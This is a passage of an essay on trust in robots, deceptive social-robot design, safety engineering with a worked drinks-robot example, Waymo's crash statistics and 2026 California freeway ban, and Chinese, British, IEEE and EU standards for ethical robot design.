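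Other researchers have changed a robot's face, body or conversation. Pagliarani and colleagues cite experiments in which cuter robot faces seemed more trustworthy and one short encounter with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. Some of that trust may be justified, because soft materials can reduce the force of an impact. But softness alone doesn't guarantee that a robot will limit its force or recover safely from a fault.

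*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of robots influencing people through their manner. People helped one robot for nearly 30% longer when its script fitted their cultural background. Another robot told people its own "secrets", and they disclosed intimate information in return. At MIT, people gave a robot called Boxie a lot of personal information because it was "adorable and unthreatening".

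Carli and Najjar argued that trust isn't a design property because two people can react to the same robot in opposite ways. Individuals do differ in this way, but these experiments suggest that designers can use a costume or a sentence to change how many people will rely on a robot, without making it more reliable, more honest or safer. An increase in trust is therefore not evidence that a robot has become more trustworthy.

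### When influence becomes deception

Berzuk and colleagues call social robots "fundamentally deceptive" because they display signs of feelings and attention that they don't have. A robot may seem to look into someone's eyes when it is only tracking a face. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that telling people about this solves the problem. People become attached to film characters they know are fictional, and may find it just as hard not to become attached to a robot.

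Their description seems too broad. In one of their own examples, a restaurant robot hesitates before taking a plate, which gives diners time to react. The diners might wrongly think the robot feels unsure, but they correctly learn that it is about to move.

A better test is whether a robot's signal depends on the truth of what it suggests. If a robot hesitates only when its sensor readings are unclear, the hesitation is informative. If it apologises after every mistake, whether or not anything has changed to prevent another, the apology gives people no reason to expect better. The delivery disguise fails this test, and so does a false statement that an exit is closer. Berzuk and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a robot closes its eyes but keeps watching through cameras elsewhere on its body. This would mislead its owner about their privacy even if the manual listed every camera.

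A false statement that persuades people to follow a robot out of a burning building could also send them to a blocked exit, because people who believe it can't tell a robot that knows a safe way out from one that is lost. Someone might still defend the statement when it gets people out, but a maker who wants people to follow the robot would do better to show that it finds the right exit.

Makers also have commercial reasons to increase trust. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that companies are using expressive faces, plush surfaces and carefully chosen demonstration videos to sell home robots before buyers have seen what the machines can do. They cite earlier work that calls cuteness in home robots a "dark pattern", a design that steers people against their own interests. A cute toy that does everything its owner expects isn't deceptive, but cuteness becomes a problem when it leads people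 to leave a robot alone with a hot pan or tell it things they would otherwise keep private.

### Trust over years of use

Two publications from 2026 try to apply this research to robots that people live with. Pagliarani and colleagues propose that a trustworthy robot needs to be safe, behave predictably, and give an accurate impression of its abilities. They support parts of this with other people's experiments, such as those on cuteness and Salem's experiment with a faulty robot. They have not yet tested whether robots that meet these requirements produce better-calibrated trust.

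*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust in a robot's performance from "relational" trust that it will respect people, much as Malle distinguished capacity trust from moral trust. The paper recommends lights that show when a microphone is on, and robots that refer uncertain decisions, such as whether somebody has fallen, to a human. The advice about lights has some support from studies in which older people were more comfortable when they could see what a device was doing.

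Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also state that people will ignore a friendly robot if it is unreliable. Salem's visitors didn't ignore theirs, but they spent only a short time with it. Someone whose robot brings the wrong drink every evening may well stop asking it for drinks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that people in many projects use a robot eagerly for the first few weeks and then lose interest, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon may mostly measure people's response to novelty.

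Short experiments can't reproduce how people slowly gain confidence in a machine that rarely fails. If a robot spills one glass in a thousand, 99% of people would see no spills in a laboratory session with ten deliveries. At ten deliveries a day, half of owners would see no spills in the first 69 days, by which time they might have stopped watching. But 97% would see at least one within a year. The robot may also change during that time, as its joints wear or its maker updates the software, while the owner still relies on what they learned in the first week.

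Researchers can't put people in real danger to see how far their trust goes, and participants usually assume that a university will keep them safe. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen to people's trust if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who live with robots for at least that long.

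## Safety engineering and the record of driverless cars

A robot that makes one serious mistake every few years is hard to study in a laboratory. Engineers who build aircraft, railways and chemical plants face the same problem, because the accidents they most want to prevent hardly ever happen. So they work out in advance what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and they keep count of accidents once the machine is in use. Driverless cars have now covered enough miles to show how well this approach works for autonomous systems.

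### From a list of hazards to a safety case

Suppose a company plans to sell 10,000 robots that carry drinks to older people at home, each making ten deliveries a day. (All figures in this example are invented.) The company's engineers start by listing what could hurt someone. The arm could hit a face, the base could trip somebody, or wine spilled on a hard floor could make a person slip.

Next, they rate each hazard by its severity and probability. If the robot spills one glass in a thousand, and one spill in 500 leads to a fall that breaks a bone, then one delivery in 500,000 results in a broken bone. Even at that low rate, 10,000 robots each making ten deliveries a day, or 36.5 million a year in total, would cause about 73 broken bones a year.

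Somebody then has to set a limit. If the limit for this hazard is one serious injury a year per 1,000 robots, the company can accept ten a year, and its current total is far higher. Engineers prefer to change the design rather than add guards or warnings, so they replace the open glass with a lidded cup. This cuts spills by 95%, to one in 20,000 deliveries, and broken bones to three or four a year.

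Even when a robot meets the limit, British safety practice expects its maker to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The maker must add a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it takes would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Suppose a sensor that detects wet floors costs £20 per robot and would prevent half of the remaining falls. Over five years, the company would spend £200,000 and prevent about nine broken bones, at roughly £22,000 each, so it should fit the sensor. A second arm to steady the cup might cost £3,000 per robot and prevent nearly all the other falls, but that would be more than £3 million per broken bone prevented, so the company could reasonably leave it out.

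Reducing one risk can also increase another. A lidded cup might be heavier and hurt more if the robot dropped it on someone's foot. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, explain that ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") applies to the risk of the whole system, and that there may be several ways to reduce that risk far enough. They found that many guidance documents outside the nuclear industry contain little about how to choose between them.

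The engineers also need to test their assumptions. If the new cup spilled once in 20,000 deliveries, the chance of 60,000 deliveries without a spill would be 0.99995⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Such a run would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. At one delivery a minute, the test would take six weeks.

Finally, they write the safety case. Its main claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe for bringing drinks to adults who live alone in flats with hard, level floors. Smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence. For instance, people who work with older adults have looked for hazards that had been overlooked, the cup passed its test, and a proof shows that the control program always keeps to its speed limit. A good safety case makes its weak points easy to find. The weakest point in this one is the guess that one spill in 500 breaks a bone, which no test of the robot can check.

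### Why safety is easier to engineer than trust or ethics

The engineers could work through this example because almost everyone agrees that broken bones are a harm, and anyone can count them. They could also compare the robot with a baseline, such as how often older people fall when they fetch their own drinks. Somebody had set a threshold, and the company would be accountable for exceeding it. Trust and ethics have only some of these advantages.

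| What helps an engineer | Safety | Trust | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what counts | Broad agreement about injury and death | Disagreement about whether trust is more than reliance | Agreement on some cases, but not on the fourth glass of wine |
| A unit to count | Injuries per million miles or deliveries | Ratings, or how often people rely on the machine, which can point in different directions | No common unit for comparing a lie with an overridden wish |
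| A baseline | Human performance of the same task | The machine's measured success rate | Human conduct, though people may want machines to do better |
| A threshold | A limit on risk | A match between trust and ability | No general threshold |
| An accountable party | The maker or operator | The maker for its claims, but hardly for each owner's attitude | The makers and users, with disputes about how to divide responsibility |

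Calibrated trust comes closest to safety, because researchers can measure the gap between owners' expectations and a robot's success rate, but only after someone has measured that rate.

Some parts of ethics are tractable too. An auditor can count how often a robot misunderstands people with different accents, or how often it shares information without permission. Ethics is harder when values conflict and people haven't agreed on how to weigh them. Safety engineers avoid much of this difficulty because societies have already spent a long time arguing about which injuries matter and who should pay for them, which is partly why safety seems like a technical subject.

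### How many miles it takes

Driverless cars have all five advantages, but deaths are so rare that showing a car is less deadly than a human driver takes an enormous amount of driving. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in m miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a company needs to drive so far without a death that a car with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives rm = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the distance needed is

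m ≈ 3/r

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, puts the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. A company would need about 272 million miles of driving to show that its cars beat that rate. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, it would have needed only 252 million. The distance grows as human drivers get safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first three months of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles.

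These distances apply only if nobody dies. After one death, the company would need to drive about 4.74/r miles, or 431 million miles at the 2025 rate. The national rate covers country roads and motorways as well as city streets, so it isn't an ideal baseline for a city taxi.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, and counts every crash involving them, whoever was at fault. The crash numbers below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

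| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | About 80 | About 440 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

The total distance is almost exactly the 272 million miles that the formula requires, but it would be enough to draw a conclusion about deaths only if none of the three worst crashes was fatal. Waymo's comparison doesn't show whether any of them was, because it groups deaths with serious injuries.

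The evidence on injuries is much stronger because there are more of them to count. With about 180 crashes, chance could easily shift the count by 27 either way, which would put the true reduction between roughly 79% and 85%. Chance matters more with only three serious crashes, but even there the reduction is very likely at least 85%.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair, because police never hear about many human crashes, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones. Waymo therefore raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that US officials estimate go unreported. This adjustment helps Waymo, but even without it, Waymo's cars would have had 74% fewer injury crashes than the roughly 690 estimated for human drivers.

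The company's figures also have some outside support. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. It also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

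Deciding what a reasonable person would report takes judgement. For example, the researchers excluded crashes in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. But even if they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's crash rate would still have been about 36% lower than human drivers'.

IIHS found that results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the differences may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

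IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven. Companies must report crashes, but not mileage, to the federal government. Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Menon and Alexander warned in 2018 that companies competing on safety might not share known problems. The good record therefore covers only Waymo and is little evidence about driverless cars in general.

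Waymo's software has also changed over those miles, a problem the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer raises in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). A crash rate averaged over several years partly describes versions no longer in use. Quartz (2026) gives Waymo's total through March as just over 220 million miles, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, a single version would have to run unchanged for 16 months without a death to beat the 2025 death rate.

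Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether the version is safe enough. It uses crash data afterwards to check that the process worked. This order is sensible because a company that waited for crash statistics before deciding would have to put people at risk to collect them.

### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them, though Sataua reports that it kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

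This was Waymo's second pause in freeway service in a year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo says it is working with officials to return to freeways.

None of this contradicts the crash statistics. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets, and its human baseline excludes freeways. The company also says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would add nothing to its crash rate, however often its cars entered closed roads.

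The regulator was right to act anyway. A car driving among road workers at freeway speed is a severe hazard, and three cars making the same mistake on one day suggests a systematic fault. Waiting for enough injuries to calculate a rate would have meant letting people get hurt. A hazard analysis can identify a danger like this before it causes harm, and a crash rate can reveal problems the analysis missed.

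The ban also shows why it helps to have an accountable party. Officials could identify the company, restrict its permit, and require it to demonstrate that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they would lift the restriction. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order covered only California, so the pause elsewhere was Waymo's decision.

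### Public trust and the record

Public trust hasn't followed the statistics closely. In a survey by the motoring association AAA in early 2025, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year before, and about six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one. About four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles came after 2024, so respondents couldn't have known about most of its record. They were also answering about self-driving vehicles in general, and most companies don't publish enough data for anyone to judge their vehicles' safety.

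Surveys find low trust in driverless cars, yet Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. Similarly, people in the maze experiments rated a robot poorly and still followed it. Waymo's passengers are a self-selected group in a few cities, however, and they may value a cheap or quiet ride more than a safe one.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that many drivers overtrust partial automation, which can steer and brake but needs a human to keep watching the road. A person might refuse to ride in a driverless taxi with a good record, yet stop paying attention in their own partially automated car.

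Calibrated trust in Waymo would depend on where the car is driving. On the city streets where Waymo operates, someone who is comfortable with an average human driver has good reason to be at least as comfortable with a Waymo. In November 2026 the same person had reason to be wary of one near freeway roadworks. Reimer says passengers expect the technology to work perfectly and shouldn't. He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about its limits, including its reliance on remote staff to help cars in difficulty.

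Reimer also thinks that if these services expand, they will have to be "magnitudes safer" than a human, not just safer. If that means at least ten times safer, Waymo already meets the standard for crashes that cause serious injuries, with one-nineteenth of the number expected. It doesn't yet meet it for crashes that cause any injury, with a little under one-fifth of the number expected.

Menon and Alexander give a reason to expect more from machines than from human drivers. A driver has an instant to react and usually escapes blame for a wrong choice, while engineers decide months earlier how a car will react. That justifies asking engineers to take more care, but it is a weaker reason to keep a car off the road when it already injures fewer people than the drivers it would replace. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same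 distance. A stricter standard for allowing the cars on the road would have lost some of that benefit.

### Who sets the limit, and who bears the risk

The choice of a human baseline is a value judgement. The average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones, and a Streetsblog USA headline called that baseline "way too low". Waymo has compared its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of a sober driver who is watching the road, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The choice may not matter much for this record, because careful drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average to match Waymo's injury rate.

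Menon and Alexander are more concerned about who gets hurt. They imagine a car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting someone. The total risk falls, but small pedestrians bear more of the remaining risk without having been asked for their consent. Less dramatic choices can have the same effect. A driverless car that keeps closer to a small car than to a lorry in the next lane protects its own passengers at the expense of the people in the small car. Menon and Alexander argue that makers must explicitly justify such transfers of risk, even when the overall risk goes down.

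Waymo's data show 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists than expected from human drivers, so people outside the cars have also benefited. Rear-end collisions causing injury were only 48% fewer than expected, at 88 instead of 169. They make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, so most of these collisions probably involved another driver hitting a Waymo from behind.

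Those drivers bear a larger share of the total risk, but they have little reason to complain, because both the total and their own risk have fallen. However, a breakdown by type of crash would miss some problems, such as a car being more likely to hit children than adults.

Engineers can share out risk according to several policies, which Menon and Alexander call risk profiles. "Fairness in improvement" means trying to reduce every risk by a similar amount. "Fairness in outcome" means dealing with the greatest risks first, even if smaller ones don't improve. Under a third profile, engineers accept more risk now in exchange for less later, for example by putting driverless cars on the road early because the experience will eventually save lives. Menon and Alexander would use this profile only to adjust the others, partly because its users may be unable to show that current risk is as low as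 reasonably practicable.

Suppose the makers of the drinks robot can afford only one improvement. A padded arm would prevent 30 bruises a year, and a better floor sensor would prevent one broken hip. Safety engineering can identify this choice and quantify the injuries, but somebody still has to decide how many bruises are as bad as a broken hip. Safety is still easier to specify than ethics in general, because everyone involved agrees that bruises and broken hips are both bad.

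### Safety belongs to the whole system

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its software had probably registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs were known to produce such jolts, and the software responded to the signal as specified.

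On this view, nobody can certify a robot as safe by inspecting only the robot. A driverless taxi also depends on maps, cleaners, remote staff, software updates, and road crews who put out cones. Menon and Alexander add that machines can together cause problems that none would cause alone, such as a traffic jam when every car picks the same fast route.

Crash statistics partly answer this objection, because they measure the whole service. If remote staff gave bad advice or a map was out of date, any resulting injuries would appear in Waymo's figures. But the statistics apply only to the system that produced them. A company that halved its remote staff, or moved the same cars to a snowy city, could not assume that its crash rate would stay the same. Engineers therefore have a larger task than it first seems, but they can still use the same method.

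### Robots that do many jobs

A driverless taxi does one job, while a general-purpose robot in a care home might make beds, carry coffee and collect laundry within an hour, and each task brings its own hazards. In *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a panel of industry and academic experts concludes that engineers can't list every situation such machines will meet. A robot that learns its behaviour may also respond badly to something missing from its training data, and its performance may drift over time.

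The panel recommends extending hazard analysis instead of abandoning it. Makers would combine several kinds of evidence, including simulation, tests and data from use. They would also define where the robot may operate, monitor it in operation, and give it a safe action to take when it can't handle a situation. For the drinks robot, that could mean putting the cup on the nearest table and calling for help. A fallback like this covers hazards that nobody listed if the robot can detect that something is wrong, but the freeway incidents suggest that machines don't always detect this.

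The panel also points out that following rules strictly can be dangerous, as when a car needs to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. The panel wants regulators to make manufacturers disclose which rules take priority over others, and when. That is a reasonable request, but ranking the rules would require ethical judgment as much as technical judgment.

Reliability is harder to achieve the more a robot does. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) consider a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes, and it would have to be 99.99% reliable to make only one. Most mistakes, such as leaving a bedsheet crooked, would harm nobody, so makers need to know which mistakes are dangerous as well as how many there are.

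Makers also lack the data that Waymo has. Suppose regulators allowed one serious injury per 10,000 years of robot use. By the same formula, makers would need 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury to show that they met the limit. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026. If all of them were identical and in constant use, they would reach that total in less than five months. But they will come from different companies, run different software and do different work. A company with 1,000 robots of one kind would need 30 years of constant use.

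The baseline for judging a robot's safety is also unclear. A driverless car can be compared with the human driver it replaces, but Menon and Alexander note that medical and companion robots may work where no human carer is available. A robot that sometimes drops a cup might seem dangerous compared with a good nurse, but safe compared with a frail person who would otherwise carry hot coffee while using a walking frame.

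Research on humanoid robots has concentrated on the dangers that are easiest to measure. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards and social or ethical questions. Collisions are a sensible place to start, but cybersecurity also affects physical safety because a hacked robot can injure people.

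### A safe robot that still wrongs someone

Even a complete hazard analysis would miss some moral wrongs. A robot might never injure anyone and still lie about whether a bottle is empty or tell a daughter how much her father drinks. Its safety case would still be accurate, and Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call it safe but not moral.

Safety engineering can push a design in the wrong direction. Limiting the robot to three glasses a day reduces the harm from alcohol, and a limit of zero would reduce it further at no extra cost in parts. Menon and Alexander explain that ALARP doesn't count benefits outside safety, so the pleasure of a glass of wine, or the dignity of choosing one, can't justify the extra risk. In practice, engineers avoid this conclusion by first deciding what the robot is for and then making that use safe. If its purpose is to bring people the drinks they ask for, a robot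 that refuses them all has failed. But whoever defines that purpose has already decided how much the user's choices matter.

Menon and Alexander propose dealing with such decisions in an "ethics case", modelled on the safety case and linked to it. Its main claim is that the machine's behaviour is ethically appropriate for the setting in which people will use it. To support this, makers would show that:

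- their engineers followed a professional code of conduct
- they specified the machine's ethics in a way that fits local law and customs
- the design and the choices about risk preserve the intent of that specification
- the machine behaves as specified
- they have looked for conflicts between its behaviour and the specification, and reduced them as far as reasonably practicable

Safety engineers already do most of this work when they trace requirements through a design and test the result. Writing the specification is the hard part. Menon and Alexander accept that people may not agree on the right ethics for a machine, and that the answer will vary between countries and uses. They suggest using legal documents and records of public consultation as evidence. This evidence would help with privacy but may not settle the question of the fourth glass.

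An ethics case could still improve on a limit a programmer chose alone. The makers would have to record who set the limit at three glasses, whom they consulted, and what the robot does when its owner objects. An auditor could check all of that, and the owner could challenge it, even if neither would have chosen the same number.

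## Standards that require ethical design

An auditor can easily check whether a company recorded its reasons for a three-glass limit, but not whether three was the right number. This is a problem for every ethical requirement in a standard, because a standard is of little use unless someone can tell who has met it. Chinese officials have dealt with it mainly by listing features that a robot must have. A British guide lists ethical hazards for makers to assess, and the IEEE, an international association of engineers, has standardised the steps of a design project.

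### China's proposed standard

On December 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list what it would require. A humanoid robot would have to:

- keep telling people that it is a robot for as long as it is on
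- have a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode
- wait for the user to confirm before any intimate physical contact
- limit "excessive" emotional companionship and never encourage emotional dependence
- obtain informed consent for collecting data, and protect private situations automatically
- encrypt biometric data, such as face scans, and delete stored data within set times
- carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter

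The standard would set duties for everyone from developers to recyclers. It would also require a robot's data to be irreversibly destroyed when the owner scraps the robot.

None of this is binding yet. The ministry is taking comments from December 3 to 9 on its plan to draw up the standard. The plan also covers eight other mandatory standards for humanoid robots, on subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, cryptography and data recording, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026). The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what is technically possible, but they also have an interest in requirements that their robots already meet.

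The ministry argues that existing standards overlook humanoids' distinctive features, including their simulated emotions. In July, China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reported the same concern among industry experts and regulators in China, who wanted clear ethical limits for companion robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes the ministry's August proposal for at least 100 key standards by 2028.

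### The science ministry's guidelines

Two days before the industry ministry's announcement, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots of all kinds. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) says that robots must carry a prominent marker of what they are and must not imitate humans in ways that could lead people to mistake them for humans. People must also be able to suspend, adjust or stop a robot when necessary.

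The guidelines set extra requirements for robots meant for children, older people or people with disabilities. According to *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026), developers should carry out a separate risk assessment for these users. If a robot offers long-term companionship, developers should consider how hard it will be for someone to give it up, and build in a way to end the relationship. Developers must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

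That last rule addresses a cause of dependence as well as its symptoms, but a company could obey it and still produce a robot that people find hard to leave. Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion robot (the figures are invented). Owners use the first for 30 minutes a day, and 60% renew their subscriptions. Owners use the second for 90 minutes a day, and 75% renew. If the company keeps the version with the higher renewal rate, it will triple the time people spend with the robot, although nobody made time a goal. An auditor who read the company's targets would find nothing forbidden. Comparing people's use before and after each update would reveal the increase, though longer use might only mean that the robot had become more helpful.

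The guidelines also cover robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory. Developers should specify which decisions the robot may make alone and when a human must confirm. 刘 (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, adds that developers should reassess the risks after a major update, a gain in autonomy or a change of setting. Li Tao of Nankai University, whom 刘 interviewed, says that oversight means a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. This is a demanding standard, because a person with a stop button can intervene but may not understand what the robot is about to do.

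### Ethical harms as hazards

BSI, the British standards body, published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. The first edition defined an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, social or environmental wellbeing. The hazards it listed included deception, loss of privacy, loss of trust and addiction to a robot. Makers assess and reduce these hazards much as safety engineers do in a hazard analysis. The guide also suggests ways to check the result, such as testing the design with users.

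For the wine robot, a maker might list both "encourages heavy drinking" and "overrides an adult's choices" as risks. This improves on a safety analysis, which would probably include only the first. But a lower limit on drinks reduces the first risk and increases the second, so the maker still has to weigh one against the other. Severity is also hard to estimate. A company can survey customers to find out how many believe their robot cares about them, but the survey won't show how much harm that belief does.

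BS 8611 contains recommendations, not requirements, so a maker can't claim to comply with it. This makes the guide hard to misuse as a seal of approval, but customers can't use it to compare robots either.

### Ethics as a design process

IEEE 7000, the main standard in the IEEE's 7000 series, dates from 2021. ISO and the IEC adopted it in 2022 as 24748-7000. It sets out how a design team should find out what people value and turn this into requirements, but it doesn't list or forbid specific features.

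A team designing the wine robot would first describe where people will use it and who it will affect, including owners, relatives and carers. It would then ask what good and harm the robot could do, how living with it might affect people's character, and what duties are at stake. These questions come from three traditions in ethics. The team would then rank the values that emerged and derive requirements from them. For example, "Respect the owner's choices" might become a requirement that only the owner can change the drinks limit. Engineers can test this requirement, and an auditor can trace it back to the value and the people who proposed it.

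Another team could follow the same steps, give more weight to the family's worries, and let the daughter set the limit instead, and both teams would have conformed to the standard. Formal proofs could likewise show only that a robot followed its makers' ranking. However, IEEE 7000 requires a team to consult people and record why it chose its ranking, so the owner would at least know what to challenge.

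Other standards in the series are more specific. IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one of the middle levels for users, a robot can explain what it has just done. At a higher level, it can answer questions about what it would do in a situation, such as Winfield's "what would you do if I fell down?". A tester can ask the question and then stage a fall to check the answer. IEEE 7014 (2024) covers simulated empathy, which China's emotional-mode rules also cover.

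### What European law requires

European law treats a robot mainly as a machine. For now, makers must comply with the Machinery Directive of 2006, which requires them to assess risks to health and safety. The directive covers some psychological harm, since makers must keep the operator's mental stress to a minimum. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces it on January 20, 2027, and covers autonomy in more detail. Where relevant, makers will have to design autonomous machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and to communicate what they will do and why. An outside body will have to assess certain safety components that rely on machine learning.

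Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. Since August 2026, it has also required makers to ensure that people are told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. China's proposal is stricter because the robot would have to keep reminding people, which could matter to someone with dementia who forgets the first notice.

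The AI Act also sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including some safety components of machines, but these duties don't bind robot makers yet. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for machinery, and the European Commission later proposed delaying it until as late as August 2028.

These laws state general aims and leave most of the engineering detail to technical standards. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards can be very precise about physical contact. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, limits the force with which a robot may press on a worker's hand to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. There is no comparable limit for stress, and no comparably precise definition of an "appropriate" response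 to a frightened person. A company therefore has to argue that it meets these requirements, instead of showing it by measurement as it can for physical contact.

### What a tester could check

The requirements from China and Europe vary in how much a tester could settle by examining the robot.

| Requirement | What a tester can check on the robot | What the maker has to do | What is left to judgement |
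|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is a robot | A light, label or spoken message works whenever the robot is on | Keep the message working after updates | Whether users understand it |
| Switch off emotional mode | One touch changes the robot's behaviour | Define which behaviour belongs to the mode | Whether ordinary politeness counts as emotional |
| Confirm intimate contact | The robot doesn't touch anyone until they confirm | List which kinds of contact count | Whether a confused or dependent person has really agreed |
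| Delete data | Nobody can recover data from a scrapped robot | Delete copies on its servers too | How long a care robot needs to keep a record |
| Carry a fixed identifier | Attempts to alter it fail | Record who supplied each part and update | How to divide blame between suppliers |
| Avoid encouraging dependence | The robot never asks people to stay, in a sample of conversations | Assess the risk and monitor use | When companionship becomes excessive |
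| Stay under human oversight | A person can stop it at any time | Assign and train the people responsible | Whether they understand it well enough to intervene |

A rule can seem to require a simple function and still depend heavily on how its terms are defined. The emotional-mode switch would be easy to test on a robot whose makers had written a separate program for hugs and compliments. If the robot runs on a foundation model, warmth may affect everything from its tone of voice to the order in which it mentions bad news. Its makers could have the switch turn off only a smiling face, and a tester would still record a pass.

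Testers can settle some of the harder questions by examining people as well as robots. American rules on child-resistant medicine packaging work this way. A panel of young children tries to open the package, and at least 80% must fail even after an adult has shown them how. At least 90% of a panel of older adults must succeed. A standard for robots could require that, after a week with a robot, nine out of ten users know when it is recording them. That would test disclosure better than checking that a recording light works. But a panel can't settle how much companionship is excessive, because people disagree about the right answer.

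### Whether any rule requires a robot to reason morally

A robot could meet most of these requirements without any moral reasoning. A label and a fixed identifier need no decisions, and the robot can follow the consent rule by not acting until the user confirms. In Moor's terms, a robot built to these rules would be an implicit ethical agent.

Two requirements are more difficult. If a care robot finds its owner unconscious, it can't get confirmation before lifting them. The makers could write an exception for emergencies or have the robot call for help, so this case needs careful rules but not necessarily a robot that weighs values. The requirement to avoid dependence is harder to reduce to rules. When a lonely man tells his robot that it is the only one he talks to, a cold reply could hurt him and a warm one could encourage him to see fewer people. A robot that handled the conversation well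 would be doing something close to moral judgement. Even so, the standard would apply only to what the robot said, not to how it decided to say it.

IEEE 7007 (2021) comes closest to machine ethics. It defines concepts and logical relationships that engineers can use to describe norms and ethical principles in robotics. These could help someone build an explicit ethical agent, but the standard doesn't require one. BS 8611 states that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and the Chinese guidelines also give people final responsibility.

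In practice, the people who write these standards have largely followed van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice to regulate makers and leave moral reasoning out of robots, though they have kept the word "ethical". The word is less misleading in "ethical design" than in "ethical robot" because it describes what the makers did, but an advertiser could easily call a robot built to these standards an "ethical robot".

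### Governance as a reason for trust

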